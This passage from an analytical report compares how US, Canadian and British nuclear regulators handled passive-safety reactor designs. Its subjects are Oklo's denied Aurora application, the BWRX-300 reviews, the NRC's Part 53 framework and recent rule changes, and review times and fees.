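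In December 2020 Oklo asked the staff to pause the review. In July 2021 it submitted two topical reports, which described general methods for choosing the accident and for the rest of its licensing approach. The staff found both reports incomplete, met with Oklo three times in September, and received revised versions in October.

The revised accident report still let a future applicant use "none, all, or a combination" of the established ways to search for hazards, according to NRC's *Topical Report Completeness Determination*. The report also did not explain how to leave a margin for uncertainty about new safety features, or who should be on the team that looks for hazards. NRC's *Topical Report Completeness Determination* for the other report cites 10 CFR 50.43(e), which requires applicants to demonstrate the performance of passive and inherent safety features through analysis, tests, experience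 or a combination of these. Oklo had left this demonstration to programmatic controls that future applicants would choose.

The staff rejected both reports on 6 January 2022 and denied the application the same day. NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) describes Oklo's information as "conceptual in nature". The denial was "without prejudice", meaning Oklo could apply again. The staff stressed that they had made no finding on the design's safety.

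### Why small size did not settle the matter

When the staff questioned the chosen accident, Oklo often pointed to the reactor's small size. In October 2020 it offered to reword its exemption requests to rely less on that accident and more on the small amount of radioactive material. This is a serious argument. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to NuScale, if the same share of material escaped as at a 3,400 MW plant with a ten-mile zone, the Aurora's zone would extend only about 0.11 miles, or 180 metres. But long-lived fission products would build up over 20 years without refuelling. Oklo put the total at less than 0.5% of that in a large reactor, and using 0.5% gives a distance of about 0.3 miles.

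The reactor's small size alone would therefore have justified a much smaller zone, of a few hundred metres. Oklo wanted the zone to end at the building's walls, which required evidence about the fuel.

Low decay heat helps only after the chain reaction has stopped. If the core kept running at 4 MW with no cooling, the 30 tonnes of steel in the earlier example would warm by 170 °C in about ten minutes instead of a day. The core would expand as it heated, which should reduce the power, as at EBR-II. But the Aurora had a different core and no pool of sodium, so Oklo would have needed its own evidence of how much and how soon the power would fall.

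I think Oklo made its task harder than necessary. Suppose the reactor loses cooling once in ten years and the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. Both would then happen together once in 100,000 years. Under NEI 18-04, the method TerraPower used, the target dose for such an event is about 110 rem, and a reactor with so little radioactive material would have a good chance of staying below it. Oklo had tried an early version of that method in a pilot with the NRC, but used its own method in the application.

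### Two short safety cases

Kairos also used one bounding accident, and the NRC accepted it for Hermes. Kairos's task was easier because it needed only a construction permit at that stage, but it had also supplied much more evidence than Oklo.

| | Hermes | Aurora |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release in the bounding accident | More than any credible accident should cause | None |
| Evidence about the fuel | Irradiation and heating tests on the same type of particle | Past experience with metal fuel, which the staff read as showing some release |
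| Shutdown equipment | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
| Groundwork | Eight topical reports | No accepted method for choosing the accident or classifying equipment |

Oklo left out calculations because it expected them to show no release, so even a small release would have undermined part of its case. Kairos had also left out calculations, but an error in one of those might reduce its margin without changing the conclusion.

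### Who was to blame

Morning Consult reported that Oklo's founders said the denial surprised them and that the work already done would not be lost. In a statement quoted by the trade journal NEI Magazine, the company said its application was the first the NRC had accepted for an advanced plant, so everyone had new things to learn. Oklo had complained in its 2020 slides that decades of guidance assumed large water-cooled reactors, and that the resulting costs would make very small plants a "non-starter". According to NRC minutes, when the staff asked for specific steps in the accident method, Oklo replied that a generic method might not allow them.

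Advocates of advanced reactors blamed the NRC's process, with some justification. The staff knew the application was incomplete but accepted it under a procedure they had invented for it, and 19 months later they had not started the full review. Opponents of the plant had argued in 2020 that the NRC should never have accepted the application.

The staff answered that they had explained what they needed in letters, audits and public meetings, and that the technical review had been on hold, at Oklo's request, for about half the time. They also described Oklo's discussions with them before it applied as "very limited". Yet in June 2020 both sides had credited at least four years of such discussions for the application's acceptance, according to Power Magazine. The staff explained that the talks had covered many subjects, but that Oklo had not incorporated their feedback and had later changed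 the design.

The NRC's process helps explain why the refusal took so long, but not why Oklo's revised report still had no definite method for finding hazards eleven months after the staff had named several it could use.

### A larger Aurora and a different authority

Oklo has since replaced the design. The new Aurora is a liquid-metal-cooled fast reactor of up to 75 MW electric, according to NRC's *Oklo Aurora Powerhouse*. That is about 50 times the output of the original. If its heat output grows in the same proportion, its decay heat one day after shutdown will be about 1 MW instead of 21 kW.

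Oklo can no longer rely on some of its old arguments. In 2020 it dismissed large sodium spills and loss of coolant flow because the heat pipes made them impossible. The new design circulates liquid metal, so it needs an analysis of leaks and lost flow. But the EBR-II tests are better evidence for the new design than for the old, because its coolant is more like EBR-II's.

The NRC still lists the new Aurora as in pre-application. Oklo has sent the agency several papers, including one on how to identify the events that start accidents, the subject on which the first application failed. In 2026 the staff approved a topical report on the plant's principal design criteria, the requirements its design must meet (NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for Topical Report Oklo-2025-RX-R012-P*). Oklo still has to show that the reactor meets them.

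For its first plant, Oklo has turned to the Department of Energy, which can authorise reactors in its pilot programme. Oklo broke ground in Idaho in September 2025. According to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026), the department approved a safety design agreement in March 2026 and, in June, a preliminary safety analysis covering hazards, accidents and safety controls. Oklo is still seeking NRC licences for future commercial operation.

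A separate Oklo reactor in Texas, built to test isotope production, started a chain reaction in August 2026, and the department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November, as World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reports. The Texas reactor gives Oklo operating experience, but the company will need data from the Aurora itself to show how that design behaves. Under the NRC's October 2026 rule, Oklo may be able to use the department's authorisation of the Idaho plant to support a later application. If the plant is running by then, Oklo could also submit measurements of the plant's fuel, cooling and shutdown. It had no such measurements for the Aurora in 2020.

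## The BWRX-300: one design before three regulators

GE Vernova Hitachi took its BWRX-300 design to regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States at about the same time. The BWRX-300 is a boiling water reactor that produces 870 MW of heat and about 300 MW of electricity, and it relies on natural circulation and passive cooling. Canada licensed construction of one at Darlington, Ontario, in April 2025. Britain finished a shorter assessment of the design that December, and NRC staff recommended a construction permit for a plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, in June 2026. The Canadian application described an earlier version with the same main safety features, so the regulators' demands differ mostly because of their rules and how far each review had to go.

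### Keeping the water in the vessel

The BWRX-300 has no pumps to push water through its core. Steam and hot water rise through the core and a tall chimney above it, and cooler water sinks around the outside. The company's main claims are about this cooling. It does not ask for the kind of credit that Kairos, TerraPower and X-energy wanted, because the fuel is a type many plants already use and the reactor sits inside a leak-tight containment.

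If a large pipe breaks, two isolation valves attached directly to the reactor vessel close, and either one can stop the leak. The vessel then keeps most of its water, so the plant does not need powerful pumps to replace it. Other valves open to connect the vessel to three isolation condensers, which are heat exchangers in pools of water above the reactor. Steam condenses in them and the water runs back to the core by gravity. One condenser is enough for any design basis accident. If the valves lose power, the isolation valves close and the condenser valves open.

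The designers could therefore leave out the pressure relief valves and many of the active safety systems of older boiling water reactors. The company claims that the plant can cool itself for seven days without power or operators. The Way-Wigner formula gives about 1.9 terajoules of decay heat over that week for an 870 MW reactor that has run for a year. That is enough to boil away about 860 tonnes of water, which would fill a cube about 9.5 m on each side.

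### Canada: a licence with three stops

Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which will own the Darlington plant, applied in October 2022. Several opponents told the hearing that the design was too incomplete to license. OPG answered that the standard plant design was 95% complete, and the regulator's staff added that countries typically issue construction licences at about 30%, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Record of Decision* (2025). The licence runs until March 2035 and does not allow OPG to load fuel. It also requires OPG to stop at three "regulatory hold points" until it has supplied further evidence:

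- Before it lays the foundation of the reactor building, OPG must supply detailed analyses of hazards and severe accidents, more information about the shutdown systems, and evidence that the plant can withstand deliberate attacks.
- Before it installs the reactor vessel, it must supply more detailed estimates of workers' radiation doses, among other things.
- Before it tests the finished plant without fuel, it must submit its programme for training and qualifying reactor workers.

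Lyman objects that regulators leave the hardest questions until much of a plant is built. The hold points partly answer this, because OPG has to deliver its severe accident analysis before it starts work on the reactor building. But a senior official decides whether to lift each hold point, based on a staff report, and the final safety analysis is still left to the operating licence stage.

Canada also uses a graded approach, in which the regulator asks for more evidence and checks more closely where the risk is greater. At Darlington this affected the depth of the review more than the safety goals. The regulator's staff were satisfied with the classification of the highest-risk equipment while still discussing lower-risk items with OPG. The numerical safety goals came from Canada's general requirements for reactor design. OPG calculated that the frequency of large radioactive releases would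 be about 7% of the permitted value, but the staff still wanted answers on individual systems.

Canadian rules let an applicant depart from the usual approach if it demonstrates "an equivalent or superior level of safety". The company had not yet demonstrated this on two subjects.

The company wants to treat ruptures in certain pipes that pass through the containment as too unlikely to require analysis of their violent effects. It offers larger engineering margins in return. The staff reported progress but did not think the company had shown equivalent safety.

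To shut down the reactor, hydraulic pressure pushes the control rods into the core from below, and battery-powered motors can drive them in if the hydraulics fail. OPG counted these as two independent means of shutdown. The regulator's staff replied that they are not fully independent because both move the same rods. The staff accepted that both drives were very unlikely to fail, but OPG still had to supply more evidence before laying the foundation.

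### The United States: a new method under old rules

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) applied in May 2025 to build a BWRX-300 at Clinch River, where it already held an early site permit. The NRC expected its review to take 17 months, according to World Nuclear News' *Clinch River application accepted for review*. Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026) reports that the staff finished their safety evaluation in June 2026 instead of November, and expected the whole review to take about 16,500 staff hours instead of 25,000. In its letter of 20 June, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the permit and partly credited topical reports submitted early for the speed of the review.

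The committee also praised how the company had organised its safety case. The company assigns safety functions to five "Defense Lines", which are based on the IAEA's levels of defence in depth and resemble the five layers in NEI 18-04. It assigns each piece of equipment a safety class based on the lines the equipment serves and the importance of its function in them.

This method fits awkwardly with the NRC's older rules (Part 50), which set specific requirements for light-water reactors. The staff found that the company planned to handle frequent upsets differently from how earlier applicants had met those rules. They had not finished reviewing the method and left the conflict to be resolved at the operating licence stage. The committee urged the staff to learn from the case how to reconcile "Defense-Line type approaches" efficiently with "prescriptive light water reactor regulatory requirements".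 TerraPower had a similar problem with its equipment classes at Kemmerer and needed an exemption.

The committee listed three technical matters for TVA to settle later.

**Stability of natural circulation.** Steam bubbles in the core weaken the chain reaction, and in a reactor without pumps they also drive the flow. Power, steam and flow affect one another with short delays, so they can start to oscillate, especially at low power. Few boiling water reactors have run on natural circulation, so the committee wants tests during the first startup. Canadian staff also asked for more stability analysis. OPG told them that in some conditions below normal operating temperature and pressure, rising power may strengthen the chain reaction instead of weakening it. The reactor's natural feedback therefore does not protect it in every state, and operators would have to control the rise in power with their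 normal procedures.

**The isolation condensers.** Fukushima Unit 1 also had isolation condensers, and the committee recalled that an unexamined interaction had disabled them in the 2011 accident. Each BWRX-300 condenser has isolation valves that must stay open for cooling but close if that condenser leaks. The valves stay in position if power fails, and a mechanical interlock should prevent anyone from shutting off more than one condenser. TVA's preliminary safety report did not describe the interlock, but TVA has promised to include it in the final report, along with other ways to cool the reactor and limit its pressure if all three condensers fail.

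In IAEA guidance, a designer "practically eliminates" an accident with a large or early release by showing that it is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The committee left open the claims of practical elimination for the BWRX-300. These claims resemble TerraPower's claim that core disruption is too improbable to design for, and they need equally good evidence about rare events.

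### Britain: a ranking of safety measures

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges designs against its Safety Assessment Principles. Under these principles, the first priority is a design that avoids the hazard. Where a hazard remains, passive measures rank above systems that start automatically, which rank above systems that operators must start by hand. The NRC's 2008 policy statement has no such ranking.

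British law requires an owner to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and inspectors use the principles to judge whether it has. A design does not pass or fail on its place in the ranking, but inspectors can ask why the designer chose a manual system where an automatic or passive one was practicable.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300 Step 2 Summary Report* (2025) recognises that the design's passive features simplify the plant and reduce its reliance on operators. But the inspectors did not ask for less proof. They wanted "very high levels of confidence" in the isolation condensers because the condensers serve several lines of defence that are supposed to be independent.

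The inspectors also found a gap in the company's PRA, which covers failures to start the condensers but omits functional failures, in which natural circulation is too weak once they have started. As with NuScale's emergency valves, a shared cause could matter far more than separate faults. Suppose each condenser independently fails to start once in 1,000 demands. All three would then fail together once in a billion demands. If a shared cause also stopped the flow in all three once in a million demands, the combined failure rate would be about 1,000 times higher. One possible shared cause is hydrogen and oxygen, which form when radiation splits some of the reactor's water and can collect in the condensers, keeping steam out. The design includes a passive device to recombine the gases, but the American committee called it "somewhat complex" and wanted further testing.

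### How far the British assessment went

The assessment had two steps, each lasting a year. At the end, the inspectors said they had found no "fundamental shortfalls", meaning nothing that could prevent them from permitting construction. They raised three formal observations, on the diversity of the control systems, pipe breaks that the isolation valves cannot seal off, and planning for decommissioning. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *BWRX-300 GDA Step 2 Statement* acknowledges that the accident analysis mostly covered a reactor at power.

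The company does not plan to continue to the third, detailed step. Nuclear Engineering International reported that it has no site in England or Wales, and that any future builder would need a further detailed assessment before safety-significant construction. The company's British head said it had completed the first two steps faster than any other developer, according to Nuclear News' *BWRX-300 SMR passes U.K. regulatory milestone* (2025).

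Westinghouse took the AP1000 through the full process and obtained a Design Acceptance Confirmation in 2017, more than ten years after the 2006 energy review that led Britain to create these assessments. The assessment of an earlier boiling water reactor ran from 2013 to 2017. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns against comparing those results with the BWRX-300's, because the BWRX-300's two-step assessment had a different scope and purpose.

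### What the regulators worked out together

American and Canadian staff wrote a joint report on the steel and concrete modules that form the reactor building and containment. Builders weld the steel plates into modules in a factory and fill them with concrete on site. British inspectors considered the method robust. After a meeting in April 2025, they concluded that the other two regulators took a consistent view and all three agreed on which areas would matter as the design developed. The regulators also shared their assessments of the computer codes for containment pressure and began writing down common expectations for the control systems.

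The regulators did not jointly decide how much credit passive cooling deserves, but their reviews were not fully independent. British inspectors, for instance, found gaps in the case for excluding pipe breaks but did not consider them fundamental, partly because the company was already doing the extra work for Canada. Relying on that work saves everyone effort, but if the Canadian staff overlook a mistake, the other regulators may be less likely to catch it.

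### Where a preference for passive safety mattered

| Claim | Canada | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation valves and condensers can do the job of emergency cooling pumps and relief valves | Accepted for construction; more analysis of small breaks due | Accepted for construction by the advisory committee; TVA to describe a backup | No fundamental objection; more evidence of reliability needed |
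| The plant has two independent ways to shut down | Not yet accepted, because both drives move the same rods | Accepted by the advisory committee, which counted boron injection as the second way | Analysis needed of accidents in which the rods fail to go in |
| A pipe will not break between the vessel and its isolation valves | More evidence needed on how the valves and vessel meet design codes | TVA to show that a break is improbable and that the core would stay cool | Formal observation; safety case needed |

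All three regulators were willing to let passive equipment replace active equipment, and Canada and the United States did so without Britain's ranking. The ranking also did not make British inspectors easier to satisfy. Their remaining questions were much like the other regulators' and came mainly from defence in depth.

Passive cooling also left some questions about operators open. The company does not plan to build the main control room to withstand the design basis earthquake, and relies instead on a protected route to a second control room. Canadian staff wanted the reasons for this before OPG laid the foundation, and British inspectors asked for proof that operators could reach the second room safely.

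The boron injection system, which can shut down the reactor if the rods fail, made the clearest move up the British ranking. Operators start it by hand in the version Britain assessed, but it starts automatically in the later Darlington version. The change came from the Canadian project, and British inspectors learned of it during their own review. They might have asked for it themselves in a longer assessment. Britain expects a designer to show in detail, before construction at a particular site, that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The BWRX-300 has not reached that stage in Britain.

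## Part 53 and the rule changes of 2025 and 2026

The NRC wrote most of its reactor rules for large water-cooled plants, so NuScale and TerraPower needed exemptions, and the BWRX-300's safety method fits the rules awkwardly. Since 29 April 2026, developers of any type of reactor have been able to use Part 53 instead. It eases staffing and security requirements for plants that can stay safe without human help, but otherwise it mostly treats passive and active equipment alike. The NRC is also changing its other rules under a presidential order of May 2025, and many of those changes would help all designs, passively safe or not.

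### What replaces the light-water rules

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework for all reactor technologies by the end of 2027 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The two existing licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, remain available, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as less prescriptive.

The older criteria often name the equipment a plant must have, such as electric power supplies, whereas Part 53 starts from the release of radioactive material. According to eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), limiting that release is the primary safety function. The applicant identifies the other functions the plant needs, such as removing heat or controlling the chain reaction, and chooses design features to perform them.

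The plant must then meet two kinds of safety criteria:

- **Design basis accidents.** A person at the edge of the exclusion area, the land the owner controls, must receive no more than 25 rem in any two hours. The same limit applies at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The analysis counts only safety-related equipment and the human actions that the rules on operation cover.
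- **All other accidents and upsets.** The applicant proposes "comprehensive risk metrics", which measure the plant's overall risk, and targets for them. The NRC has to find both acceptable.

To show that it meets the second kind, the applicant needs a PRA, another systematic risk evaluation or a combination of the two, and the owner must update it at least every five years. The evaluation has to include a systematic search for possible failures, which Oklo never supplied. The applicant must also demonstrate every design feature through analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these. Applicants already had to meet essentially the same burden of proof for new passive features under the older rules.

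### Where a passive or inherent feature can help

| Subject | What the owner can gain | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staffing | Operators who do not need individual NRC licences | The plant handles accidents without credited human action |
| Security | Exemption from most rules on guarding against sabotage | No attack the NRC assumes could cause more than 25 rem, even without guards or operators |
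| Siting | A smaller site, closer to a town | Calculated accident doses |
| Emergency planning | The newer rule, 10 CFR 50.160, with its scalable zone | The plant is of a type that rule covers |
| Equipment classes | Fewer items under the strictest quality rules | What the plant relies on to stay within 25 rem |

Only the staffing and security tests depend on whether the plant can do without people. The siting test depends on the dose, regardless of how the designer keeps it low. A population centre of more than about 25,000 people must normally be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the edge of the low-population zone. If a low-dose design shrinks that zone's radius from 3 miles to 0.3, the minimum distance falls from 4 miles to 0.4. Whatever the design, an applicant that cannot meet the distance rule can instead try to justify the site by comparing its risks and benefits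 to society.

The three equipment classes closely resemble those in NEI 18-04. Part 53 names passive and inherent features in its requirement that applicants describe how they divide safety functions among people, automation, active equipment, passive equipment and inherent characteristics. Unlike Britain's principles, it does not rank them.

### Operators at an invented plant

A plant must meet all five conditions in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) to pass the staffing test and be classed as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility".

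Suppose a small gas-cooled reactor loses its decay heat through the vessel wall without pumps. Its weak point is the steam generator, where a tube breaks about once in 200 years and lets water into the core. Unless someone stops the water, the dose at the site boundary passes 25 rem after eight hours and reaches 30 rem within two more hours. In the first version of the design, an operator closes a valve by hand to stop the water.

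1. **The plant must meet the safety criteria without human action.** It fails, because 30 rem is above the limit. The designer adds a safety-related valve that closes automatically when sensors detect moisture, which cuts the dose to 0.1 rem.
2. **The risk evaluation must show that each event meets its target without human action.** If the valve fails once in 1,000 demands, the 30 rem accident has a frequency of 1/200 × 1/1,000 = 5E-6 per year. The NEI 18-04 target at that frequency is about 170 rem, so the plant passes.
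3. **No safety function may depend on credited human action.** The plant passes, because hardware now performs every function.
4. **Credible human errors must not disable the safety features, and equipment failures must not credibly call for manual operation.** The plant fails, because a technician could leave the moisture sensors switched off after maintenance. The designer adds an interlock that keeps the reactor from running without them.
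5. **Human actions must not be important to defence in depth.** The plant depends on one valve to keep the water out, so reviewers may want an operator to be ready to close another. The designer adds a second automatic valve of a different type, and the plant passes.

The designer has met the test by adding sensors, valves and an interlock. A plant with powered pumps could in principle also meet it, if the pumps started automatically and nobody could disable them by mistake. The test therefore rewards independence from operators more than passive safety, although a passive design usually has less equipment to protect from human error.

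A simpler design would keep so little water in the steam system that the dose would stay below 1 rem even if all the water entered the core. That is also below the NEI 18-04 target of about 1.6 rem for an event that happens once in 200 years, so this design would meet both limits without a valve.

The reward is substantial.

| | Ordinary plant | Self-reliant plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licences | The NRC licenses each operator for six years | A general licence covers everyone in the job |
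| Examinations | The NRC approves each one in advance | The NRC approves the programme and may attend |
| Medical checks | A doctor examines each operator every two years | No equivalent in the operator rules |
| Supervision | Senior operators supervise | No separate senior grade |
| Staff numbers | The applicant justifies them with human factors analysis | Enough people to monitor the reactor continually |

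Oklo proposed something similar in 2020, with "onsite monitors" for the Aurora. Part 53 now allows such an arrangement, but the applicant has to supply the accident analysis that Oklo's application lacked. Operators at a self-reliant plant must still be able to shut down the reactor immediately, and the owner must make sure the plant continues to meet the five conditions.

### Guards at the same plant

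The security test is whether a plant has any "achievable target sets". A target set is a group of equipment whose loss could lead to a large release. According to eCFR's *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a target set is achievable if the NRC's assumed attackers could disable the equipment, the result would irreversibly exceed the 25 rem limit, and nobody could prevent the release once the attack was over.

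At the hypothetical plant, attackers could break the steam generator tubes and disable both automatic valves. The low frequency of 5E-6 per year would not apply, because the attackers would cause these failures on purpose. There are three possible outcomes.

- If the attackers could hold the site for more than eight hours, the target set is achievable and the owner needs a full security programme.
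- If guards or police could end the attack sooner and operators could then shut off the water, the target set is not achievable. But the owner has counted on active measures, so it needs a security programme that makes sure they would work.
- If the plant has too little water to cause a high dose, and attackers have no other way to exceed 25 rem, the owner is exempt from the rest of the section.

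A design could therefore pass the staffing test but fail to earn the security exemption. A passive system such as a high water tank will drain without an operator, but an attacker can blow a hole in it. It is much harder to sabotage an inherent limit on how much energy or water the plant contains.

Exempt plants still have some security duties. According to eCFR's *Security programs* (2026), every owner must protect nuclear material as its type and quantity require and run a cybersecurity programme. Exempt plants can use separate rules for deciding who may enter, but these still require background checks and fingerprinting.

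### What commenters wanted and what the NRC changed

The NRC published its proposed Part 53 in October 2024 and received 152 submissions containing 915 comments. The NRC (2026) explained what it had changed in response and why it had rejected the other comments.

Much of the argument was about the quantitative health objectives, the limits on early deaths and fatal cancers that NEI 18-04 applies to a plant's total risk. An earlier staff draft put the objectives in the rule itself, but the Commission rejected this in March 2024. One commenter wanted them back, arguing that health should come before efficiency. Others feared they would become compulsory in practice, because no applicant could develop a new measure of risk and win approval for it within a single licence review. The NRC left them out of the rule but named them as one acceptable choice and promised guidance on alternatives.

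The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the requirement for risk metrics was too subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new plants are as safe as existing ones. The NRC replied that the requirement was clear enough. The objection has some merit, because two applicants could choose different measures and the rule sets no numerical value for either. In practice, the outcome will depend on what NRC staff accept in the first few reviews.

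NEI wanted the NRC to delete Part 53's section on defence in depth because Parts 50 and 52 have no such section. The NRC refused, explaining that the older rules provide defence in depth through many detailed requirements. Without either those requirements or the section, it said, a designer could propose measures that prevented accidents but did nothing to limit them.

The NRC softened one sentence in that section, which now says that the safety analysis may not rely "exclusively" on a single engineered design feature, human action or programmatic control, however robust. When commenters asked about inherent characteristics, the NRC answered that the wording does not prevent applicants from taking credit for them. A designer may therefore be able to rely more heavily on a property of the fuel than on a single cooling loop. But the applicant must still prove the property and allow for uncertainty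 about it. Part 53 also defines defence in depth as two or more independent layers.

Several other requests concerned how much analysis a low-risk plant should need:

- Commenters wanted alternatives to a PRA, and the NRC added the option of other systematic risk evaluations.
- One commenter proposed dropping the health objectives for plants whose accidents would cause less than 1 rem at the site boundary. The NRC saw no need, because the objectives were already optional.
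- NEI wanted a traditional option based on the single-failure criterion. The NRC declined to add one, since Part 53 is meant as an alternative to that approach.
- Two commenters wanted the rule to focus on keeping risk well below the target instead of calculating it precisely. The NRC did not change the text, but agreed that a large margin can help justify a less rigorous analysis.

The last answer could save developers of simple designs some of the most expensive calculations. It also creates a circular problem that the NRC will have to watch for, because an applicant needs some reliable analysis to show that the margin is large.

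### The order behind the other changes

Congress pressed the NRC again in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. It calls for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and an 18-month deadline for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type.

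The NRC presented Part 53 as part of this effort when it issued the rule in March 2026, although work on it had begun years earlier. The NRC (2026) said in its press release that applicants would no longer need exemptions from requirements based on light-water reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and think application costs could fall by half.

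In May the NRC then proposed Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors "with comparable risk profiles". In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, and *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called it possibly the most consequential in a generation. In September, according to Newsroom America, the NRC announced proposed changes to licensing and oversight that would also give existing plants more flexibility.

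The overhaul was still a proposal on 22 October, when the NRC completed its rule on designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised. The NRC described the rule as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order.

### Credit for another department's approval

The October rule gives applicants a third way to show that "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative" safety features work. They can now cite a demonstration reactor that either department has authorised, if tests have shown that it can operate safely. The NRC made the same change to Part 53.

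The executive order went further, saying the NRC should look only at risks that arise from the new commercial use and not revisit those the other department had already addressed. The final rule leaves the applicant responsible for meeting every NRC requirement. The applicant must also identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The NRC clarified the applicant's responsibility after receiving 136 comment submissions.

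How much the rule relaxes the burden of proof depends on how closely the NRC staff check the earlier work. Measurements from a working reactor are better evidence than the scale models and calculations available for the AP600, and it would be wasteful to ignore them. But a demonstration reactor may run for only a few years, perhaps at lower power than the commercial plant, and may never undergo the accidents that matter most. An authorisation also means only that another department was satisfied with a particular experiment, perhaps at a remote site, which does not establish that a larger plant near a town would be safe.

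### Do the changes favour safer designs?

Supporters can point to the staffing and security provisions, which deny the lightest treatment to any plant that needs operators to control an accident or guards to prevent one. The savings from lighter requirements would last for the plant's whole life, so designers have a reason to remove hazards early instead of adding people and procedures later. Designs with low accident doses also get smaller sites and fewer safety-related parts. The NRC previously granted such benefits mostly through exemptions and special methods, and NuScale spent almost seven years getting one of these methods approved. With published tests, a developer can better predict what it will gain from a safer design.

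The opposing case is that much of the relief has no such condition. An applicant with a conventional design can use Part 53, choose its own risk metrics and do without the single-failure criterion if it meets the same criteria as other applicants. The September proposal would extend flexibility to operating plants. The November rule that narrows the ACRS's role also applies across designs. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported that change, according to Newsroom America.

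The 18-month limit illustrates the problem. A simple design with good evidence may need no more than 18 months anyway, so the limit helps it little. The limit most helps an application that would otherwise have taken much longer because the design is complicated or the evidence is poor. The NRC can still refuse such an application, but it would have to do so under pressure to approve reactors faster.

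An 18-month limit could force a decision before a safety problem is found. If the limit had applied to NuScale's first design from the day the company filed in December 2016, the NRC would have had to decide by June 2018, about 20 months before ACRS members raised the boron problem. However, a tighter schedule might have led the company or the staff to find the problem sooner, and because NuScale was seeking a design certification, a later licence review would have offered another chance to find it.

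The Hermes and Long Mott reviews suggest that 18 months can be enough for a construction permit, but in both cases the NRC left much of the difficult proof for the operating licence. The staff can defer far less when a company applies for that licence, or for a combined licence to build and operate.

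## Does licensing reward a simpler safety case?

Regulators have accepted designs in which gravity, natural circulation and coated fuel particles do what conventional equipment does in older plants. But the time and money they spent on each review had little to do with how simple the plant was. Reviews go faster when the application needs less new evidence, either because the NRC has already studied a similar design or because the developer is asking only for a construction permit.

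The months in the table run from the NRC's acceptance of the application to the staff's final safety evaluation, except where the table gives another start or end point.

| Case | Feature claimed | Evidence demanded | Credit granted | Refused or deferred | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP1000 | Gravity and natural circulation cool the core | Scale-model tests; a PRA without the backups | No safety-grade diesel generators | Freedom to neglect important backups | At most 33, from filing |
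| NuScale, first design | Cooling without electric power | Valve tests; boron analysis | No safety-grade power | Finality on three parts; recovery procedures | 41 |
| NuScale, planning method | Small, slow releases | A PRA of all hazards; earthquake screening | A method that can end the zone at the site boundary | A zone for any actual site | Almost 84, from filing to approval |
| Hermes | Fuel particles and salt hold radioactive material | Fuel heating tests; one bounding accident | No conventional containment | Nine research tasks; combustible gas | 18 |
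| Natrium | Core feedback; air cooling | A PRA that sorts events by frequency and dose | No conventional containment; fewer safety-related items | Core disruption; sodium fires | 18 |
| Xe-100 | Fuel particles; heat conduction | A fuel test programme; accident doses | No conventional containment | Fuel test results; air or water in the core | Under 18 |
| Aurora | No release in any credible accident | A systematic hazard search; fuel data | None | The whole application | 19, to denial |
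| BWRX-300 at Clinch River | Valves and condensers replace pumps | Analysis of pipe breaks and condensers | Staff support for a permit | Stability tests; claims that some accidents are practically impossible | Under 12 |

### When the clock starts and stops

Published comparisons of review times often measure different periods. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025) contrasts the 27 months that the NRC first planned for Natrium with 46 months for the AP1000. But the 27 months end with the safety evaluation, while the 46 end with the certification rule in January 2006. The NRC published the AP1000's safety evaluation in 2004, at most 33 months after Westinghouse applied. Measured to the safety evaluation, NuScale's first review took longer than the AP1000's, even though NuScale's plant had fewer safety systems.

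The safety review is also only part of the wait. According to the NRC, Kairos applied for the Hermes permit in September 2021 and received it 26 months later, in December 2023. The safety review took 18 of those months. The wait was about 24 months for Natrium and 19 for the Xe-100, although their safety reviews were about as long as Hermes's. Much of the time saved recently has therefore come from the steps before and after the safety review. The Commission's mandatory hearing on Hermes took about four months, and Hiser (2023), in *Hermes Construction Permit Application Mandatory Hearing Resource Estimate*, estimated that it would need 1,500 staff hours. For Hermes 2, the Commission relied on written documents and finished in ten weeks.

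A plant that gets its permit quickly may still be built late. The NRC finished the Hermes review three months ahead of schedule, but Kairos now expects to complete construction in 2028 instead of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator extends Hermes 1 reactor construction deadline*.

### Staff hours, fees and what applicants spend

Applicants pay for the NRC's time by the hour. NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives a range of 108,000 to 257,104 staff hours for six design certifications. Construction permits need far fewer. NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2024) estimates 27,000 hours for Natrium, and its *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Schedule and Resource Estimate* (2025) estimates 28,500 for the Xe-100. According to NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, the completed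 reviews came in 11% below estimate for Natrium and 43% below for Hermes 2.

| Review | Staff hours | Cost at the full rate of $318 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design certification, average of six | 179,395 | $57 million |
| Xe-100 permit, estimate | 28,500 | $9.1 million |
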